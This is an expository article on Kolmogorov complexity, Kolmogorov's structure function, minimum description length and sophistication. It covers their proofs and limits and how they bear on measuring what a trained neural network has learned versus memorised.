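# Kolmogorov structure functions and sophistication as measures of what a trained model has learned

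## How a description splits into structure and noise

Algorithmic statistics is a branch of information theory that gives a two-part description of a single piece of data, such as a text, an image or any other string of bits. The first part, the model, contains the regularities, and the second contains the rest, which counts as noise. Andrei Kolmogorov presented this idea in two talks in 1974, along with the structure function, which shows how large the model has to be. Other researchers later introduced sophistication, another measure of that size. Both measures are relevant to trained neural networks because a network's weights mix general patterns with accidental details of the training examples, and nobody can tell the two apart by looking at the weights.

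Suppose one string of a million bits repeats 01 throughout, and another records a million tosses of a fair coin. A very short program, "print 01 500,000 times", produces the first. For the second, there is almost certainly nothing better than a program that contains all million bits and an instruction to print them. The lengths of their shortest descriptions therefore differ by about as much as they can for two strings of this size. Yet neither string offers much to learn, because a single line is enough to state the whole pattern of the first or everything general about the second ("independent tosses of a fair coin").

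Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, make the same comparison with more familiar data. Highly repetitive code holds little information of any kind. Configuration files full of random keys and hashes hold a great deal, but almost none of it is learnable. Data with rich structure, such as the inner workings of an algorithm or photographs of animals, falls between the two in total information. A measure of structure should therefore be low for both the repetitive code and the random files. The theory nevertheless starts from the length of the shortest description, which is high for the random files.

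### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts. Ray Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s. In the usual version, no valid program is the beginning of another, so one can put two programs end to end and still tell where the first stops. The conditional complexity K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input.

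The definition leaves the programming language open, but the choice has a limited effect. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the standard argument with LISP and Java. A Java translator written in LISP, followed by the shortest Java program for x, also prints x. The LISP complexity of x therefore exceeds its Java complexity by at most the length of the translator, and the same argument works in the other direction. The two complexities differ by at most a constant, written O(1), which depends on the languages but not on x. This constant hardly matters for a string of many millions of bits. For a string of forty bits, it can be larger than the complexity itself, so saying that the string "has complexity 23" without naming the language means very little.

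Most strings have no short description. There are 2^n strings of n bits, but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n−k bits, so fewer than one string in 2^k has a program that saves more than k bits. With k = 20, that is fewer than one in a million, which is why we can be so confident about the coin-flip string without examining it.

It is harder to be confident about a particular string, because no program computes K(x) for every x. Suppose one did. Then a second program could take a number m, go through all strings in order, and print the first one with complexity at least m. This second program has some fixed length c, and supplying m takes roughly 2 log m more bits (logarithms here are to base 2), or about 60 bits when m is a billion. The printed string would then have a description of about c + 60 bits, even though its complexity is at least a billion. For large enough m this is a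 contradiction, whatever the value of c.

The length of a compressed file plus the program that unpacks it is still an upper bound on K(x), up to the usual constant, because together they describe the original. A longer search may find a better bound, but in general there is no way to tell whether the current one is close. The description lengths that researchers report for real datasets and networks are also upper bounds, and someone may still find a shorter description.

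### Two-part codes and typical members

Paul Vitányi's standard example of a two-part description starts with an astronomer's record of the planets' positions over many nights. The astronomer can transmit the record digit by digit, or send the law of gravity with the parameters for these observations, followed by the small error between the predicted and measured position for each entry. In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi writes the second version as a string pd, where p is the law with its parameters and d accounts for the measurement errors. Another year of observations makes d much longer but barely changes p.

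Kolmogorov made this exact by letting the model be a finite set S of strings, with x among them. In the astronomer's case, S could be the set of all records that stay within the instrument's error of the predicted orbits. A program that lists the members of S takes K(S) bits. The position of x in that list takes another log|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. From these two pieces anyone can recover x, so

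K(x) ≤ K(S) + log|S| + O(1).

A two-part code describes a string x by specifying a set S that contains it, then giving the index of x within S. For example, suppose x records a million tosses of a biased coin, with exactly 100,000 heads in no particular order. Let S contain every million-bit string with exactly 100,000 ones. Specifying S requires only the length and the number of ones, which take well under a hundred bits on top of a short fixed program. The index takes about 469,000 bits. The full description is therefore less than half the literal length of x, and the index is all noise.

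A set can contain x and still describe it badly. The string of a million zeros belongs to the set of all million-bit strings, and its index there is a million bits long, although a far shorter program prints it. Here the set misses the one thing worth saying about the string. Randomness deficiency measures how much a set misses:

δ(x|S) = log|S| − K(x|S).

The first term is the length of the index. The second is the length of the shortest description of x given S. When the two are about equal, x has no simple property that singles it out from the other members, so it counts as a typical member of S. For the million zeros, the deficiency is close to a million bits.

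Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) prove in *Algorithmic statistics* that a string drawn at random from a proposed model has a deficiency above c bits with probability at most 2^−c. The deficiency therefore works like a test statistic. If x has a deficiency above 30 bits, either the model is wrong or an event with a probability of less than one in a billion has occurred.

Typicality alone does not make a good model, because every string is perfectly typical of the set that contains only itself. Vereshchagin and Shen give a less obvious example. Start with the set of all n-bit strings, which is a good model for a coin-flip string x, and remove an unrelated string y that is just as random. x is still typical of the remaining set, with a randomness deficiency near zero. But a description of the new set has to include y, so the model grows from about log n bits to about n bits, and the added bits are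 irrelevant to x. The total K(S) + log|S| doubles from about n to about 2n. Detecting irrelevant detail in a model therefore requires the length of the whole two-part code.

### Why a network's loss is a code length

Neural networks output probabilities, so we need a version of the theory for distributions. In a code where no word is the beginning of another, the word lengths l can be any for which the terms 2^−l add up to at most 1. For example, the words 0, 10, 110 and 111 reach this limit, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1. The probabilities in any distribution P also add up to 1, so there is such a code that gives each x a word of −log P(x) bits, rounded up. If the data follow P, no other such code is shorter on average by more than a bit.

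A set S is then the special case in which each member has probability 1/|S|, so the code length is again log|S|. The two-part code becomes K(x) ≤ K(P) − log P(x) + O(1), and the randomness deficiency becomes −log P(x) − K(x|P). The choice between sets and distributions matters little. From any distribution P, Vereshchagin and Shen build a set that does nearly as well by collecting all strings that are about as probable as x or more probable, with a loss of order log n bits for a string of length n.

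A language model is a distribution of this kind. Given the tokens so far (words or pieces of words), it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the product of these probabilities along a text is the probability of the whole text. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, and each term is the cross-entropy loss on one token, which training reduces. The same holds for a network that predicts labels. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that the loss on an example is the number of bits needed to encode the correct label using the network's predictions. Training software usually reports the loss in nats, which are based on natural logarithms, so one divides by ln 2 to get bits. A loss of 2 nats per token is about 2.89 bits, so a text of 1,000 tokens would take about 2,890 bits to encode.

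Arithmetic coding produces an actual file of nearly this length. It lays out all possible texts in dictionary order along the line from 0 to 1, gives each text an interval as wide as its probability, and sends just enough binary digits to identify the right interval. The overhead is at most 2 bits for the entire text, however long, according to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026). The paper also proves that, conversely, any efficient compressor that preserves dictionary order yields an efficient next-token predictor whose average loss is no greater than the compressor's average code length.

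The restriction to order-preserving compressors matters because prediction and compression are the same ability in a language model, but not in compressors in general. Modern cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. Mazor and colleagues show that if they do exist, an efficient compressor can shrink some data to the theoretical minimum even though every efficient predictor does badly on them.

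### The minimum description length principle

The loss covers only the second part of the code. A receiver can decode those 2,890 bits only with the same network at hand, and the network takes bits to describe as well. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, counts both. It says to choose the model M for which

L(M) + L(D|M)

is smallest, where L(M) is the number of bits that describe the model and L(D|M) is the number that describe the data D with the model's help. In the astronomer's case, one could add correction terms to the law until the orbits ran through every measured point. The errors would vanish from the second part, but the corrections would take at least as many bits in the first, so MDL keeps the plain law. This is its protection against overfitting.

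Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed, so practical MDL replaces it with codes that the sender and receiver agree on beforehand. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives the simplest case, in which the two parties share a list of nine codes and the sender names the best one for the data, which takes log 9, or about 3.2 bits. This first part of the description is the same length however complicated the nine codes are, because its length depends on what the parties agreed.

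The split is harder to define for a neural network because it depends on how the weights are encoded. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the two-part code length for a network that predicts labels as the number of bits for the weights plus the total loss on the labels, minimized over the weights. The weights have to be rounded before they can be transmitted, and the choice of precision shifts the balance between the two parts. The code for the rounded weights is also a choice. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) stresses how much freedom this leaves, since the probabilities assigned to different weights in advance determine the length of their description.

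Even with perfect codes, minimizing the total description length doesn't always determine how to split a string into structure and noise. The coin-flip string x has two two-part descriptions of the same length, up to a logarithmic term. One uses the set of all million-bit strings and a million-bit index. The other uses the set that contains only x, which takes a million bits to describe and needs no index. The first treats the whole string as noise, while the second puts it all in the model. Grünwald and Vitányi observe that MDL in its ideal form gives no basis for choosing between them. Algorithmic statistics breaks the tie by taking the simplest model among those that reach the shortest total length, and both the structure function and sophistication build on that rule.

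Training a network involves no such rule. A network that memorises its training examples reaches a very low loss, so the second part of the code nearly disappears, but the weights now contain memorised noise, which is information about particular training examples that does not help to predict new ones.

The size of a trained network's stored file is not a reliable measure of how much information the network contains. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, consider a network with billions of parameters that starts from random weights and trains on only a few data points. It must have a short description, since the training procedure, the random seed and those few points are enough to rebuild it. Yet its weights typically look neither sparse nor repetitive, and compressing them directly still produces a file that grows with the number of parameters. Even a good estimate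 of the true description length would not show how many of those bits are structure and how many are noise.

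## The structure function and the smallest adequate model

Kolmogorov separated structure from noise by limiting the length of the model's description, where the model is a set containing x. He took the smallest such set that can be described in at most α bits and examined how its size changes as α grows.

Kolmogorov gave two talks on the idea. There is no written version of the one at a symposium in Tallinn, which some accounts date to 1973, and only an abstract of a few lines from the other, given to the Moscow Mathematical Society in April 1974. Thomas Cover, an information theorist who heard the Tallinn talk, recalled "taking many long hours trying to understand the motivation". *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, published by Vereshchagin and Vitányi some thirty years later, contains the full analysis.

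### The curve and the line beneath it

The structure function of a string x is

h_x(α) = min { log|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ α }.

Its value is the length of the index that picks x out of the smallest set within the budget.

A larger budget never makes the smallest set larger, so the curve never rises. For a string of n bits, it starts at about n, because roughly log n bits are enough to describe the set of all n-bit strings. It reaches 0 when α is about K(x), which is enough bits to describe the set that contains only x.

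The curve also has a floor. A model and an index together describe x, so their total length cannot be less than K(x), apart from a constant. Hence

h_x(α) ≥ K(x) − α.

The right-hand side is a diagonal, known as the sufficiency line, that falls by one bit for each bit of α. Where the curve touches this line, the two-part code is as short as the shortest possible description of x, and a model that achieves this is a sufficient statistic. The minimal sufficient statistic is the simplest of these models, at the first point where the curve meets the line. Its complexity is the amount of structure in x, and the bits left for the index are noise.

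The term "sufficient statistic" comes from Ronald Fisher, who in 1922 asked that a statistic summarise all the relevant information in a sample. For tosses of a biased coin, the number of heads does this, because once you know it, the order of the tosses gives no further information about the bias. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that the shortest program for x, plus a constant number of bits, is enough to compute any algorithmic sufficient statistic for x. Such a model therefore cannot contain irrelevant detail, like the unrelated string y that spoiled a good model in the previous section.

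### A string of 1,000 bits

Let x be a string of 1,000 bits with 100 ones and no other pattern. For simplicity, we treat the length as known and ignore constants. The set of all 1,000-bit strings then takes no bits to describe, and identifying x within it takes an index of 1,000 bits. A model that specifies the number of ones, which lies between 0 and 1,000, takes about 10 bits. About 2^464 strings have exactly 100 ones, so the index shrinks to 464 bits, 536 fewer than before. Since x has no other pattern, this index doesn't compress, and K(x) is about 474 bits.

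From there, each bit added to the model shortens the index by only one bit. We can list the strings with 100 ones in dictionary order, cut the list in half, and add to the model which half contains x. This makes the model one bit longer and the index one bit shorter. We can keep halving the list until only x is left, and the model then takes all 474 bits.

| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the index | Total | Excess over K(x) |
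|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000-bit strings | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 526 |
| Strings with fewer than 125 ones | 3 | 536 | 539 | 65 |
| Strings with exactly 100 ones | 10 | 464 | 474 | 0 |
| One of 1,024 equal slices of the previous set | 20 | 454 | 474 | 0 |
| x alone | 474 | 0 | 474 | 0 |

The model in the second row takes 3 bits because it specifies one of eight equal ranges for the number of ones. It achieves most of the saving but is still 65 bits above the line. The third row is the minimal sufficient statistic. Simpler models underfit, and more complex ones overfit because each added bit describes an accidental feature of this particular string.

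The theorems in this field hold only to within a few multiples of log n. Here log n is about 10 bits, so the example is only a guide to the shape of the curve. For the million-bit string with 100,000 ones in the previous section, a few multiples of log n is tiny compared with the drop of about 531,000 bits.

The condition that x has no other pattern is essential. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of a string in the same set as x that has all its ones first, followed by all its zeros. A very short program prints this string, so the 464-bit index is almost entirely unnecessary and the set is not a sufficient statistic. Such exceptions are rare, for the same reason that most strings have no short description.

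For any string, cutting a set into slices turns a simple model into a more complex one with the same total description length, but the reverse is often impossible. Vereshchagin and Shen therefore prefer the larger set, which is the simpler model, when two descriptions have the same total length. This justifies the rule that breaks ties in favour of the simplest model.

Such a model is useful for lossy compression. To send a picture of rain over a narrow channel, one can say only that it shows rain and let the receiver place the drops at random. If there are enough bits to describe the minimal sufficient statistic, the receiver can draw a random member of that set, and it will almost certainly share all the simple properties of the original. With fewer bits, some of these properties are lost.

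### Total length and goodness of fit

Two companion functions are also minimums over the sets S that contain x and take at most α bits to describe. The first, λ_x(α), is the smallest total K(S) + log|S|. MDL minimizes the same total, but without the limit on K(S). The second, β_x(α), is the lowest randomness deficiency of x, so it measures how well the best of these models fits x.

Of the three functions, β_x has the most obvious purpose, and for a long time nobody could say why Kolmogorov had chosen h_x instead. Vereshchagin and Vitányi settled the matter by proving that

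β_x(α) = λ_x(α) − K(x) = h_x(α) + α − K(x),

up to terms of order log n in both α and the values. The height of the curve above the sufficiency line is therefore the misfit of the best model at that budget. In the table, the last column is also the randomness deficiency of x in each set.

Half of the proof uses the fact that we can describe x by describing S and then describing x given S. This gives K(x) ≤ K(S) + K(x|S), so the deficiency log|S| − K(x|S) is at most K(S) + log|S| − K(x). If the total length K(S) + log|S| is close to K(x), the deficiency is small and S fits x well.

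The other half has to rule out a model that fits much better than its total length suggests, unless an equally good model with a shorter total exists. Such a set S must contain some number k of bits that x does not determine. Vereshchagin and Shen explain how to get rid of them:

1. x must belong to about 2^k sets that are as simple and as small as S. If there were far fewer, x and a short serial number would be enough to identify S.
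2. Suppose that these sets take i bits to describe and have 2^j members each. There are at most about 2^i such sets, with 2^(i+j) places in total, so at most 2^(i+j−k) strings can belong to 2^k of them.
3. Group those strings into new sets of 2^j members. About 2^(i−k) new sets are enough, so naming one takes only i − k bits.

One of the new sets contains x, is as small as S, and has a description k bits shorter. The full proof also has to form the new sets while the search for the old ones is still running, because we cannot tell when that search is complete.

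The theorem holds with certainty for each individual string, whereas the usual guarantees in statistics hold with high probability over many possible samples. It also does not assume that the class of allowed models contains the "true" one. If a fair coin produced the million zeros of the previous section, it would be their true cause but a bad model of them. The theorem concerns the model for which the data are most nearly typical. Vitányi (2003), in *Algorithmic Statistics and Kolmogorov's Structure Functions*, compares the class of models to a magnifying glass. One looks for the position that gives the best focus, even if none makes the object perfectly sharp. When α is too small to allow an adequate model, minimizing the two-part code still yields a model that fits about as well as any within the budget.

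The length of the second part has to be log|S|, or −log P(x) for a distribution P. Compressing further, to K(x|S), would break the guarantee. For a string of n zeros, a fair coin and a coin that always lands on zero would then score equally well, because "print n zeros" is a short description whichever coin one assumes. With −log P(x), the string takes n bits under the fair coin and none under the other. A network's loss is a code length of the form −log P(x).

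The structure function is even more closely linked to prediction. Suppose a predictor reads x bit by bit and gives a probability for each next bit, with a loss of −log p when the actual bit had probability p. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that the lowest total loss on x, among predictors of complexity at most α, equals h_x(α) up to logarithmic terms. A set S containing x can be turned into a predictor. Among the members that agree with x so far, the share that continue with a 1 is the probability that the next bit is 1. Each bit of x narrows the set, and by the time only x is left the losses add up to log|S|. Conversely, at most 2^m strings can give a predictor a total loss of m bits or less, so these strings form a set whose log-size is at most m. Plots of loss against network size can only approximate this curve of lowest loss against predictor complexity.

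### Which curves occur

Up to logarithmic terms, every structure function starts at n or below, reaches 0 at K(x), and falls by at least one bit for each added bit of α. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that for any curve that meets these conditions, some string has a structure function that follows it within a margin of error. This margin depends on log n and on the complexity of the curve, so the match is close only for curves with a simple description. *Algorithmic statistics revisited* (2015) also notes this dependence.

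The proof constructs the string by first listing all the sets that would push the structure function of their members below a given curve. Together these sets contain fewer than 2^n strings, so at least one n-bit string belongs to none of them. The proof uses the first such string in dictionary order. This string's structure function cannot go below the curve, and a counting argument shows that it does not stay far above it.

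K(x) alone does not determine how much structure x contains. Among long strings of the same length and complexity, the minimal sufficient statistic can range from a few bits to nearly the complexity of the string itself.

The curve can also have several steps. It may fall by only one bit per extra bit of budget for a long stretch, as if only noise were left, and then drop sharply when the budget becomes large enough for a better model. The curve must already be on the sufficiency line for such a stretch to show that no structure is left, and locating that line requires K(x).

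### Stochastic and antistochastic strings

Kolmogorov's abstract calls a string random in a negative sense if it has no simple definition, and random in a positive, probabilistic sense only if its curve also comes down at a small α and then falls by about one bit for each bit added to α. A string is called stochastic if its curve reaches the sufficiency line at an α of at most a few multiples of log n. Nearly all records of fair or biased coin tosses are stochastic, as are simple strings such as a million zeros.

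*Some properties of antistochastic strings* (2014) gives the name "antistochastic" to strings at the opposite extreme. Banerjee (2026), in *Orbits as Strong Models*, defines them by the condition that h_x(α) is about n − α for every α below K(x). Suppose that such a string has 1,000 bits and a complexity of 500, again ignoring logarithmic terms. With a budget of 499 bits, the smallest set containing it has about 2^501 members. The total length is still 1,000 bits, and the randomness deficiency is still 500. At around 500 bits the curve drops abruptly to 0, because the budget is now large enough to describe the string itself. According to *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (2020), no model below that threshold does better than one that lists some of the string's bits and leaves the others open.

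This implies that the first 400 bits of the string are incompressible. If they had a 300-bit description, the set of all 1,000-bit strings that begin with them would be a 300-bit model with a 600-bit index, and the total of 900 bits would contradict the curve. More surprisingly, any 500 of the 1,000 bits are enough to recover the rest with only a logarithmic amount of extra information. Alexey Milovanov discovered this property and used it to derive a known result about codes that recover messages with missing parts.

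Whether such strings occur outside mathematics is disputed. Leonid Levin told Kolmogorov in the 1970s that the curve can take almost any shape, but he never published the result. Strings that stay far from the line must contain a lot of information about which programs halt, and Levin did not believe that such strings could exist in the world. A theorem in the survey by Vereshchagin and Shen supports this view. It concerns the n-bit strings for which every model has either a complexity or a randomness deficiency above α. A fixed program with access to random bits prints one of these strings with probability at most 2^−α times a factor that grows only polynomially with n.

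This bound also contains a factor that can double with each bit of the program's length, so it excludes very little for a process that takes millions of bits to describe. Because of this, Vereshchagin and Vitányi think that strings without a simple adequate model may be common, for example when a complex process yields only a small sample. If the sample is very large relative to the complexity of the process, the curve should reach the line early. Levin's doubts are therefore strongest for data from simple sources, and they are no reason to expect the minimal sufficient statistic of ordinary text or images to be small.

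The form of the data also matters. The shortest program for x, a string of K(x) bits, is incompressible, so it is a typical member of the set of all strings of its length and counts as stochastic, even if x is antistochastic. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that recoding the data with a computable bijection on the set of all strings changes the curve by no more than about the complexity of the bijection. Replacing x with its shortest program is not such a recoding, because it is not computable and most strings are not the shortest program for anything.

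### What can be computed

In principle, a search can find the best model for a budget of α bits. It runs all programs within that budget in parallel, a few steps of each in turn, and keeps the smallest set containing x that any of them has printed so far. This gives an upper bound on h_x(α) that can only improve and becomes exact after some finite time. The same method works for λ_x(α). In both cases, as with K(x), there is no general way to tell when the bound has become exact.

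The fit, β_x(α), is harder to approximate because finding new sets can lower the estimate, while finding shorter descriptions of x within a known set can raise it. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that no procedure approaches β_x steadily from above or from below, even with a large margin of error. For a string of n bits, a margin of n/3 is not enough from below.

Vereshchagin and Shen illustrate the practical side with a contest among several scientists to explain the same data. Ideally, the prize would go to the simplest explanation with a negligible randomness deficiency. But nobody can compute the deficiency, and a scientist whose explanation has a negligible one cannot prove it to the others. The total length of a written explanation is easy to check, though, and because the two curves are equal, the contest can be judged by total length. The shortest total so far is also an upper bound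 on the sum of K(x) and the deficiency of the explanation that achieved it.

This is enough for someone who wants a good model, but measuring how much structure x contains requires the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that no algorithm given x and K(x) can find this number in general, even to within n/(10 log n) bits, which is about 5,000 bits for a million-bit string. Andrei Muchnik proved a converse, that an algorithm given x, K(x) and the complexity of the minimal sufficient statistic can compute the whole curve to good accuracy.

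Practical methods therefore restrict the class of models, and the general theorems may not hold for the restricted class. Banerjee studies one restriction, which allows only sets whose members can be mapped to one another by a group of linear transformations. Some strings have a very simple minimal sufficient statistic in the general theory, but within this class the simplest sufficient model for such a string is about as complex as the string itself. A restricted search can therefore assign nearly every bit of a string to the model when almost all of them are noise.

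## Sophistication and the difficulties in defining it

Sophistication expresses the amount of structure in a string as a number, the complexity of the simplest model of which the string is a typical member. Moshe Koppel introduced the term in the 1980s for infinite sequences, with programs as models. Ming Li and Vitányi, and independently Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow, later simplified the definition for finite strings. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, state it in essentially this form:

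soph_c(x) = min { |p| : p halts on every input, p(d) = x for some d, and |p| + |d| ≤ K(x) + c }.

The program p is the model and its input d is the noise. The slack c is the number of bits by which the two-part code may exceed the shortest description of x.

Plus Magazine's *Information is sophistication* gives the simple example of a program, "double each bit", that prints 000011111100110011 from the input 001110101. The program contains the one regularity in the output, and the input contains the rest of the information. A string made by joining the triples 010 and 101 in random order has a slightly more complex structure, so it needs a longer program.

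The definition of sophistication fails unless p is required to halt on every input. A universal program u can run any other program, so if p prints x from d, then u prints x from the pair (p, d). The model is then u, which has the same length for every string, and all the structure is in the input. Vitányi proves that sophistication would then be zero for all data, up to a constant. The halting requirement excludes u because some of the programs it can run never halt.

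Mota, Aaronson and colleagues proposed a version with finite sets in 2013, which Finzi and colleagues also use:

soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S and K(x|S) ≥ log|S| − c }.

The condition limits the randomness deficiency of x in S to c bits. This gives nearly the same value as requiring a short two-part code, by the theorem on the three curves in the previous section.

Sets and programs can also be converted into each other. A set S becomes a program that prints the member with a given index, or the first member if the index is too large. A program p becomes the set of everything it prints from inputs of the same length as d. We can list this set in full only because p always halts. Bédard and Bergeron (2022), in *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence*, note that such conversions, including those to and from probability distributions, change the complexity of the model by at most a logarithmic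 term. "Effective complexity", which the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed in the 1990s, also agrees with sophistication to within a logarithmic term.

### What the slack does

On a plot of the structure function, soph_c(x) is the smallest α at which the curve is within c bits of the sufficiency line. The table in the previous section lists models for a 1,000-bit string with 100 ones. With a slack of c = 20 bits, the simplest of these models allowed is the one that specifies the exact number of ones, which takes 10 bits to describe. A slack of 65 bits also allows the 3-bit model, and a slack of 526 bits allows the set of all 1,000-bit strings, which takes 0 bits.

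The curve for this string drops steeply and then runs along the line, so small changes in the slack don't affect the sophistication. Other curves run just above the line for almost their whole length and touch it only near K(x). For these, the sophistication is close to K(x) if the slack is slightly smaller than the gap between the curve and the line, and close to zero if the slack is slightly larger. Antunes and colleagues prove that, for every large enough length n, there are strings whose sophistication falls from nearly n to a few multiples of log n when the slack increases by a few multiples of log n. Even a constant increase in the slack can lower the sophistication by three quarters of the string's length.

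The sophistication of a string, soph_c(x), is a function of the allowed slack c and not a single number. Antunes and Fortnow's "coarse sophistication" reduces it to one number by minimizing soph_c(x) + c over all values of c, which adds one bit to a model's score for each bit of slack it needs. Bédard and Bergeron keep the whole curve and treat each large drop as marking a separate useful description of the same data, just as a gas has both a simple thermodynamic description and a far longer molecular one. For strings with several such drops, this seems the better choice, because any single number favours one of the descriptions.

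### Sophistication and logical depth

Charles Bennett's logical depth measures structure by computing time. In the version that Antunes and colleagues use, the depth of a string x is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and is at most c bits longer than the shortest one. A string of a million zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A coin-flip string is also shallow, because its shortest program contains the string and only has to copy it out. A deep string has a short program that takes a very long time to print it.

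We can compare a running time of t steps with a program length by replacing the time with the length of the shortest program that runs for at least t steps and then halts. This scale is extremely coarse because a short loop can count to 10^100, so even 10^100 steps corresponds to very few bits. Antunes and Fortnow showed in *Sophistication Revisited* that coarse sophistication is roughly equivalent to a form of depth on this scale. Antunes and colleagues extended the result to ordinary sophistication, which equals depth up to logarithmic changes in the value and the slack.

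For one direction, suppose p is the model of x and d is the input from which p produces x. Because p halts on every input, a program only slightly longer than p can run p on every input of the same length as d and find the longest running time. Producing x from d therefore takes no longer than a time that a program of about |p| bits can compute.

In the other direction, let r be a short program for x, and let q be the shortest program that runs at least as long as r. We can use q as a timer in the model "run the input program for as long as q runs, then stop". This model halts on every input and prints x when given r. The two-part code is too long by about the length of q, but those bits are redundant. Every program shorter than q either halts before r does or never halts, so we can tell from r's running time which of them halt. A complete proof has to remove this redundancy.

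A string is therefore highly sophisticated only if unpacking its short descriptions takes longer than any short program can run before halting. One example is the string that records, for each of the 2^n − 1 programs shorter than n bits, whether it halts. The number of these programs that halt can be written in about n bits, and the whole string can be recovered from it by running all the programs in parallel until that many have halted. The string's complexity is thus close to n, and nearly all of it counts as structure. By contrast, the first million binary digits of π have low sophistication, since a short program computes them in modest time.

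### No provable examples

Vitányi proves that for every n, some string of n bits has a sophistication of at least n − log n − 2 log log n, up to a constant. For a million bits, this leaves about 29 bits of noise, ignoring the constant. But nobody can prove that any particular long string is one of these.

Finzi and colleagues explain this with a theorem of Chaitin's about proofs of high complexity. The argument is like the earlier one that no program computes K(x), except that the program searches through proofs instead of strings. Suppose we could prove from some set of axioms that the sophistication of some string x is above L, for arbitrarily large L. A short program could then find the first such proof for a given L and print its x, so K(x) would be far below L. But sophistication is never more than a constant above K(x), so K(x) can't be far below L. This bound holds because a program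 that ignores its input and prints x always halts and is a valid model. For any consistent set of axioms, therefore, no such proof exists once L is above some constant.

Kolmogorov complexity has the same limitation but remains useful, because tossing a coin repeatedly will almost certainly produce a string with high complexity. This argument only partly applies to sophistication, because coin tosses almost never produce a sophisticated string.

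### Data from simple sources

Suppose a short program lists the members of a set S, and we pick one of them, x, by flipping coins. As noted in the first section, the randomness deficiency of x in S exceeds c bits with probability at most 2^−c. When the deficiency is at most c bits, x satisfies the condition in the set-based definition, so its sophistication is at most K(S), which is no more than the length of the program.

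The same argument applies to any short program that turns coin flips into data and always halts, except that a distribution replaces the set. If the program may run forever on some coin flips, highly sophisticated outputs are still very unlikely, by the theorem in Vereshchagin and Shen's survey described in the previous section.

For pure noise this is the right answer, and for data from a long and complicated source the bound is too weak to matter. The difficult cases are simple rules that produce intricate results. Aaronson points out in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* that the state of a simple deterministic system after t steps can be described in about log t bits, by stating the rule and the number of steps. After a trillion steps that number takes about 40 bits, however elaborate the patterns have become. Finzi and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned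 strong strategies for board games by playing against itself. The rules of the game, the learning procedure and the random choices are enough to reproduce the strategies, so the strategies have almost no sophistication beyond that of the rules and the procedure.

Someone can know the rules of chess without knowing how to play well, and a measure of what a network has learned should reflect that difference, even though one can defend the result above by saying that the strategies contain nothing beyond the rules. One remedy, which epiplexity adopts, is to limit computing time.

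### Models that describe halting programs

A model can have the right length even if we learn nothing about the data from it. Péter Gács, John Tromp and Vitányi found a family of models, now called universal models, that includes a nearly simplest sufficient model for every string.

To build them, we run all programs of at most m bits in parallel and list each string when a program first prints it. If the finished list has 22 strings, which is 10110 in binary, or 16 + 4 + 2, we cut it into blocks of 16, 4 and 2 strings. If x is the eighteenth string, it lies in the block of four. The digits 101 and the number of digits left out locate that block, and two more bits locate x within it. This takes about log 22 bits in total, apart from small overheads. With m equal to K(x), the same construction describes any x in about K(x) bits.

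The model in this code is a block of strings whose programs halted at about the same stage of the search. Its description consists of the leading digits of a count of strings with short programs, and for a longer list these digits contain a lot of information about which programs halt. Unrelated strings can share a model. Antunes and colleagues cite work arguing that in some cases one can hardly interpret such a model as x with the noise removed.

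This is consistent with the earlier result that a short program can compute any sufficient model from the shortest program for x, because that result doesn't limit how long the computation takes. To find the block that contains x, the program has to wait for x to appear in the list, and it would run forever on a string that never appears.

Nikolai Vereshchagin's solution was to admit only strong models, which generally excludes the universal models. A set is a strong model of x if a short program that halts on every input can compute the set from x. Alexey Milovanov then showed that strong models are essentially the classes in a simple grouping of all strings. A program that always halts assigns a model to every string, so it can group all strings by the model they receive. For example, a program can count the ones in a string and list all strings of the same length with that many ones.

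But Vereshchagin also proved that some strings, which Banerjee calls "strange", have no strong minimal sufficient statistic. For a strange string, one has to choose between a model that depends on facts about halting programs and a strong model that is more complex than the minimum. The second choice can make the sophistication much larger. According to Antunes and colleagues, strings for which this happens can occur with non-negligible probability in some statistical experiments.

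Strange strings are probably a minor problem in practice. When a string x is drawn at random from a simple set, that set is a strong model for x, because a short program can ignore x and print the set. Milovanov showed that for every possible shape of the structure function there is a string for which strong models do as well as arbitrary ones, and Banerjee describes such "normal" strings as the common case.

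### The critique by Bloem and colleagues

Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans (2015), in *Two Problems for Sophistication*, go further and argue that it may be impossible to measure sophistication objectively. Their presentation, *The problem of Sophistication*, lists the conditions for a satisfactory measure. The measure should capture structure, its value and its distance from K(x) should have no upper limit, and changing the universal machine (in effect, the programming language) should change its value by at most a constant. Kolmogorov complexity satisfies the last condition, which is why we can treat it as a property of the data.

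Some proposals fail because they take the shortest program for x and count only the part that specifies a machine, not the part that serves as input. That count depends on how the universal machine numbers other machines. Bloem and colleagues describe a valid universal machine that writes these numbers as long rows of zeros, so a machine that normally takes 400 bits to describe needs at least 2^400 zeros. K(x) changes by only a constant, because the shortest program can first switch to a more efficient universal machine, but the count of machine bits can change by more than a constant. The definitions in this section avoid the problem by using the length of the shortest description of the model, K(S), or the length of any suitable program.

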